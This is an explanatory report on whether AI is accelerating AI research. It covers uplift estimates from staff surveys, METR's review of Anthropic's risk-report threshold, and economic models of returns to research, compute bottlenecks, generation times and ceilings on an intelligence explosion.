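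Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. As researchers make the easy improvements, each further one takes more work, so research effort has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. Suppose effort previously had to double every year. If software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, researchers use up a year's worth of easy ideas in about five months, and effort has to double every five months. Hiring and new chips still increase effort only at the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the uplift needed today is about 10, and considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible. This step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been responsible for the faster pace.

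A tenfold uplift, in Cotra's sense, means that a researcher gets ten days of work done in one, as if thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. This differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and have to explain things to one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

### Can researchers judge their own speed?

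Anthropic's employees report a similar number. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they voted with emoji, and their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Earlier surveys produced lower figures, as would be expected if the models were improving. According to a discussion in *wunan's Shortform*, Anthropic published a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a later claim of 4. The table shows the acceleration of progress each figure would imply, found by running the first two steps of Cotra's calculation backwards. It assumes that software used to contribute between half and two thirds of progress, and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

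| Survey | Reported labour uplift | Implied pace of software progress | Implied pace of all progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier heavy users (median) | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2–1.3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| October 2026 polls (average) | 12 | 3.5 times | 2.2–2.6 times |

The last row is slightly above METR's estimate of 2, and accounting for ideas getting harder to find would lower it. The polls and the benchmark trend are therefore consistent, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Cotra's assumptions allow a wide range of uplifts and a few very high votes can easily raise an average.

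People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a trial for METR in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

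That trial tested the models of early 2025, and its main result is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up. By then the method had become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The raw results therefore probably understated the speedup. Many developers also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time per task no longer measured how much they got done.

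The surveys could contain the same error as the original trial, in which developers took about 1.5 times as long as they thought (1.19/0.80). If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor, their real uplift would be about 8 instead of 12, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. An error of that size could make a small slowdown look like a speed-up, but it couldn't account for all of a twelvefold gain. The error could be much larger now, however, because someone whose AI does a task alone has to guess how long it would have taken by hand.

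People may also count work they would never have done without AI. When researchers had time for fewer experiments, they presumably skipped the less promising ones. Someone who now runs ten experiments in the time one used to take may truthfully report being ten times as fast, but the nine extra experiments are worth less than the first.

The way a company runs its surveys also affects the results. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic used the survey to argue that its model could not yet automate research, so the mistake made AI look less useful than the actual responses did. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to define uplift precisely and suggested that an outside organisation question the staff instead.

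### When does an acceleration count as dramatic?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, commits the company to watching for this kind of speed-up. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

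Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

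In its 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR's assessment came out on 5 November, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

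The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so measurement alone could hardly have shown when Anthropic met the threshold. The choice of baseline matters too. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If 2024 and 2025 were slow years for Anthropic, its pace could be double METR's baseline and still less than double the policy's. A threshold that depends on expectations avoids some of these problems, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

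### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

Some sceptics accept that AI helps with AI research but doubt that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

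One of Naam's arguments was that the data showed no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR partly answered this by finding faster progress at Anthropic, using scores for internal models that outsiders could not see in September. But that finding covers one company, the figure for all developers is only 1.4, and one doubling of the pace is not yet a runaway acceleration. METR also obtained much better data, which Naam had called for, but the public has only a small part of it because of the redactions.

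METR's estimate doesn't weaken his argument that real research is harder than benchmarks, because it covers well-specified tasks, and METR described the link between those and broader ability as uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR only of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

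Naam also argued that AI speeds up actual progress by less than impressive figures for its usefulness suggest. The gap between a twelvefold uplift and a doubled pace is an example. He thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra assumes the same in her third step. Naam and Cotra disagree about whether AI will improve fast enough to stay ahead of the growing difficulty.

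METR's findings bear on that question only indirectly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says they made him expect automated AI research considerably sooner and made him moderately more confident that it would then accelerate by itself. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though its training compute grew no faster. This is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. It isn't evidence against milder views, in which scarce compute keeps progress from speeding up beyond several times today's pace.

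Davidson also noted that the faster progress counts against the sceptical position even if AI did not cause it. If AI did cause it, better models add more to research than he had thought. If not, improvements must have become easier to find than he had thought, unless other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster than before. Easier improvements would also strengthen the loop once AI does the research.

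## Would automated AI research keep accelerating by itself?

AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a runaway acceleration. If a company handed all its research to AI and progress became five times as fast, that pace could then hold, fade or keep rising. Better AI supplies more research labour, which raises the pace, but each improvement uses up an idea and makes the next idea harder to find.

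In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the work grows faster than the workforce. The doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last.

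### The condition for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same contest in a formula that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, the research labour that people and AI supply. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

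Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ. As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Since A^(−β) shrinks as software improves, growth slows unless companies hire fast enough to offset the decline.

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the case where progress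 slows and 1.7 in the case where it accelerates.

The assumption that E is proportional to A is reasonable for efficiency gains, because halving the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run two for the same money. It is weaker for capability gains, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. The formula also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

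### What different values of r would mean

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

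The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 19 months. Its λ of 1.40 is also higher than economists normally assume. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual assumption is that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

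Forethought worked through a case where r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months, and progress keeps slowing afterwards. Forethought very roughly likened that 30-fold gain to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the same gain takes ten weeks.

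An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a burst of very fast progress when AI first takes over the research. The speed of that burst depends on how much labour the AI supplies at the start.

### How large would the automated workforce be?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives an AI workforce of about 20 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

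The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that no computing power is set aside for customers. Forethought pointed out that the first AI to match experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But that disadvantage would shrink as software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

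Forethought's rough guess was that a workforce thousands of times larger would make progress only three to six times as fast, cutting the time for efficiency to double from about six months to one or two. The example from Chan and colleagues starts from today's pace, without this initial jump.

### How fast does AI software improve?

Researchers estimate r from past years, when people did the research. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady exponential rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1.

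Estimates of how fast software improves differ widely. The table shows figures collected by Chan and colleagues, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and by Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A gain of 2 times means the same result takes half the computing power a year later.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Collected by |
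| --- | --- | --- |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | Tadepalli |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | Tadepalli |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | Tadepalli |
| Running downloadable models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | Tadepalli |
| All stages of developing a model | 3.5 or 10 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
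| Training efficiency, recent models | 6.3 times | Chan and colleagues |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Early training, later fine-tuning and running a finished model can improve at different rates. But the two estimates for all stages of development are meant to measure the same thing, and they differ almost threefold. The recent figures are especially uncertain because companies have published little about how much compute they have used since 2024.

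### How strong is the evidence that r exceeds 1?

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three subfields. The central estimates are 1.9 for language models (90% interval 1.1 to 3.2), 1.3 for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and 1.2 for the third subfield (0.4 to 2.7). Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.8.

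Tadepalli's own central estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He pools four measures of efficiency, which together imply growth of 2.5 times a year, and compares this with the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which was about 2.4 times a year. Researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments. If that counts as part of research effort, effort grew about 3.2 times a year and r falls to 0.8.

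Growing compute also makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better software. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The experiments accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations that help more as models get larger. If only that remaining factor, equivalent to 1.1 times a year, counted as useful software progress, r would be about 0.1.

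That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size. But the formula describes AI research with flat compute, and nobody has observed a long period of that.

The estimates also use training efficiency as a stand-in for overall software quality. An automated workforce grows when AI becomes cheaper to run or better at research, and the returns to those improvements could differ from the returns to training efficiency. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, so they could be too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring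 field and ignores differences in ability.

Even a good estimate from the past might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such formulas on growth of a few percent a year. With vastly more labour, research might run into problems that have to be solved one after another, however many people or machines are available. On present evidence, r could easily be above or below 1, though most central estimates are somewhat above it.

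### When AI does only part of the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues developed a test for the stage before that, when humans still do some of it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which its output changes when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating even when human staff and compute stay fixed.

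Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. They estimate from Epoch's data that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the ECI, Epoch's combined index of capability, by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

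Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. They think even this estimate is too high, because staff probably overestimated their uplift and because labour is only one part of research effort.

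However, the threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest figure in the table, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

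The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of 12 in informal polls. A rise in uplift from 4 to 12 would exceed 15% per ECI point if the models behind the two figures were less than eight points apart. If labour counts for only half of research effort, as Cotra assumed, the gap would have to be less than four points. Anthropic's best internal models have no public ECI score, so outsiders can't check how large the gap is.

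Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September 2026, two months before METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been. The two results don't conflict. METR estimated how fast models were improving while Anthropic was still hiring and adding chips, whereas Cunningham and colleagues examined whether progress would keep speeding up without new hires or chips.

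A loop too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the pace of progress. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency from human effort leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% instead of 1%. But progress would fade if human effort and compute stopped growing.

### More researchers or better ones?

Measuring software quality with a single number implies that enough weak researchers could replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

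An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

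The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as given above. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. After removing the part of horizon growth due to larger training runs, he estimated the returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

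The capability estimate depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli inferred from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he also included tasks of one to four hours, his estimate of the share of long tasks rose, which lowered the returns to about 1.4, still above 1.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for his inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out experiment compute. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The 49% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the rate of efficiency progress. Learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty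 about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

Tadepalli's model obscures one route to an explosion, in which an AI chooses research directions far better than any person. In the model, this advantage counts only as efficiency because it gives the AI no extra tasks to automate. The model also never reaches full automation, because a small share of tasks always remains for people.

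### How quickly can the loop turn?

Formulas like the one Chan and colleagues use treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped with the next. In practice, a company has to develop an improvement, build it into a model and start using that model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

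The most extreme kind of acceleration, in which software quality becomes infinite by a certain date, requires infinitely many improvements before that date. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers keep speeding up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. But this works only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if there is any minimum time between generations, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each generation.

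A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be extremely fast, and the minimum doesn't by itself keep an explosion manageable. Suppose software quality starts at 1 and improves at a monthly rate equal to its square. If it improves continuously, it becomes infinite after one month. If it improves in monthly steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five months.

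Ord considers a different pattern plausible, in which each generation improves software by about the same proportion. Progress accelerates as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth continues at a constant, much faster exponential rate, then levels off as software approaches its limits. For example, if each generation doubled software quality and took at least a month, progress would stop accelerating at 12 doublings a year.

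Generation times range from seconds for changes to the tools around a model, to months for a new training run, to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software doubles every 12 days or so by the 17th month. If a generation still took three months at that point, it would have to deliver roughly eight doublings.

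Ord's results also limit what anyone can learn from watching an acceleration. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, the growth rate would keep rising, but capability would never become infinite in finite time. Past returns can't show whether an acceleration will continue, because returns may change at levels nobody has reached. In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he finds an intelligence explosion credible but that self-improvement probably won't set one off.

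### How far could software improve?

Even if r is well above 1 at first, it has to fall below 1 eventually, because there is a limit to what any given chip can do. Some parts of AI development are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's potential, so it can become at most twice as efficient. If AI improves only parts like this, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

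Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion could hit. Even a perfect neural network might be far less capable than the best possible design. Training data might lack information that AI needs for some skills. Progress might also stall early because of weaknesses in the system that started the explosion. An explosion could therefore end well short of the limits of intelligence, and explosions that began from different systems could end at different levels.

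The ceiling on software improvement matters as much as r. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software has improved about 500-fold by the time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. If the ceiling were 100 times today's level, progress would reach at most six times today's pace before it stopped. If the ceiling were a million times today's level, software would reach it about seven weeks after the 500-fold improvement, provided nothing else slowed it down.

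In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) included both r and a ceiling in their model, along with the initial speed-up from automation and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. According to Forethought's summary, they think fully automated research is about 60% likely to fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates from compute and software together, though software alone would have to supply all of it.

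Training compute has grown about 4.5 times a year. If algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3 times a year, three years of progress in both is a gain of roughly 2,500 times, and a million-fold gain takes a little over five years. To illustrate a million-fold gain, Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a company might go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

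Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The most speculative part is the ceiling, which they estimated by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and having others review the answers. In a reply to a reader, one of the two accepted that their range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very large explosions more likely.

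## Could limits on experiments and time hold back automated research?

The formula for self-sustaining acceleration includes only research labour, but experiments also need computing power. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model's design will help, so companies train models with and without the change and compare them. If the stock of chips were fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power.

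In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers raised compute as a possible limit on automated research in 11 conversations and data in 5.

### How easily can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the standard formula, research effort F depends on experiment compute K and research labour L:

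F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute matters relative to labour. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets the limit. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, K^γ × L^(1−γ), which Cotra used to estimate labour uplift at Anthropic.

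Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour rises 1,000-fold. At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so research effort rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At σ = 2 the exponent is ½, and effort rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or 266. The table shows the increase for these and other cases.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
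| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Even when compute limits the pace of software progress, the limit can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a σ of about 0.83 to illustrate the case for a bottleneck. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year of progress at today's pace would take 12 days. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, because extra labour could no longer compensate.

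Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that σ also changes how large r, the returns to research effort, has to be for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

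Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guess that compute has a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. Even in the middle case, r would then have to exceed 3, well above 1.9, the highest of their central estimates.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace researchers with compute, and barely more if it can't. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

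Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. An alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than raw compute. The number of these experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. This model gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

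The answer reverses because compute became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. For example, if compute becomes 10 times cheaper but the largest training runs become 100 times larger, each full-sized experiment costs 10 times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the baseline model, they were buying more compute as its price fell, as one would expect if it could replace labour. The alternative model uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose, so the growing share suggests that companies couldn't do without these experiments.

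The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments, which is the main input in the alternative model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

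History gives some reason to doubt a very low σ for raw compute. Compute per researcher has grown enormously, and if compute and researchers were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should by now have made extra compute nearly useless. This evidence doesn't count against the alternative model. The largest training runs grew too, so companies may not have gained many more full-sized experiments.

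Recent progress at Anthropic is more direct evidence against a severe bottleneck. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of AI labour could raise the pace of software progress much beyond double, but Cotra estimated that AI had made it two to three times as fast. A σ of 0.83 is still entirely possible.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Researchers may not need full-sized experiments if they can learn enough from small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

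One innovation that became more valuable as models grew was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece after another, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a fairly modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer.

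Extrapolated to 2023, the experimental results accounted for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. (Tadepalli used an earlier figure of nearly 7,000.) The Transformer supplied a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale, supplied a further factor of 3.7. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

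If these results hold, much of the progress came from a few old ideas that gave larger gains as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. Using Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress would still have come from the Transformer.

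In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman, a research fellow there, is concerned that breakthroughs like the Transformer show their advantage only at large scale, while automated researchers would each have little compute for experiments. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each has a thousandth as much compute. In small tests, the next breakthrough might look no better than a well-tuned version of the current method, so its discoverer would drop it. The company could pool its compute and run a few large experiments instead, but then most of its researchers would have no experiments to run.

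Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviews past advances and reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A reader on LessWrong, where it also appeared, objected that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale. This is a good objection, because the Transformer already had a large advantage in 2017, and a training run of that size would now take less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. An automated researcher with a small share of a modern company's chips could have discovered the Transformer. But small tests might not reveal which of many slightly promising ideas will keep improving with scale.

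Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new kinds of improvement possible, and that researchers have had little time to explore the ones available at today's scale. Progress on a fixed stock of modern chips could therefore be faster than it would have been on a fixed stock of older ones.

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

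Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, the whole job gets done 1/((1−p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 5.3. If AI does that 90% instantly, the speed-up is 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

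*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to science in general. It supposes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the results of the one before. More AI agents can speed up the routine part but not the chain, so science goes at most ten times as fast. That is close to a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could fit a century of biology into five to ten years. However, the limit assumes that AI can't produce the insights faster than people do.

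In 2025 a critic used Amdahl's law to challenge *AI 2027*, whose supporting forecasts have AI speeding up research 25-fold, then 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold. If AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI becomes much better than people at 190 of them but no better at the other ten, those ten limit the overall speedup. If they make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

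The scenario's forecasters replied that they had accounted for such bottlenecks. In their forecasts, the largest speed-ups come only after AI has surpassed the best human researchers at essentially every part of improving AI. By then, no part of the work would have to wait for humans. The critic accepted that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding these milestones.

This reply addresses the tasks that people still have to do, but it makes the milestones harder to reach, since an AI that is brilliant at most of research but poor at a few parts wouldn't meet them. It also doesn't address experiments. Superhuman AI researchers would still have to wait for models to train, whereas a huge population of superhuman mathematicians could prove theorems without waiting for anything.

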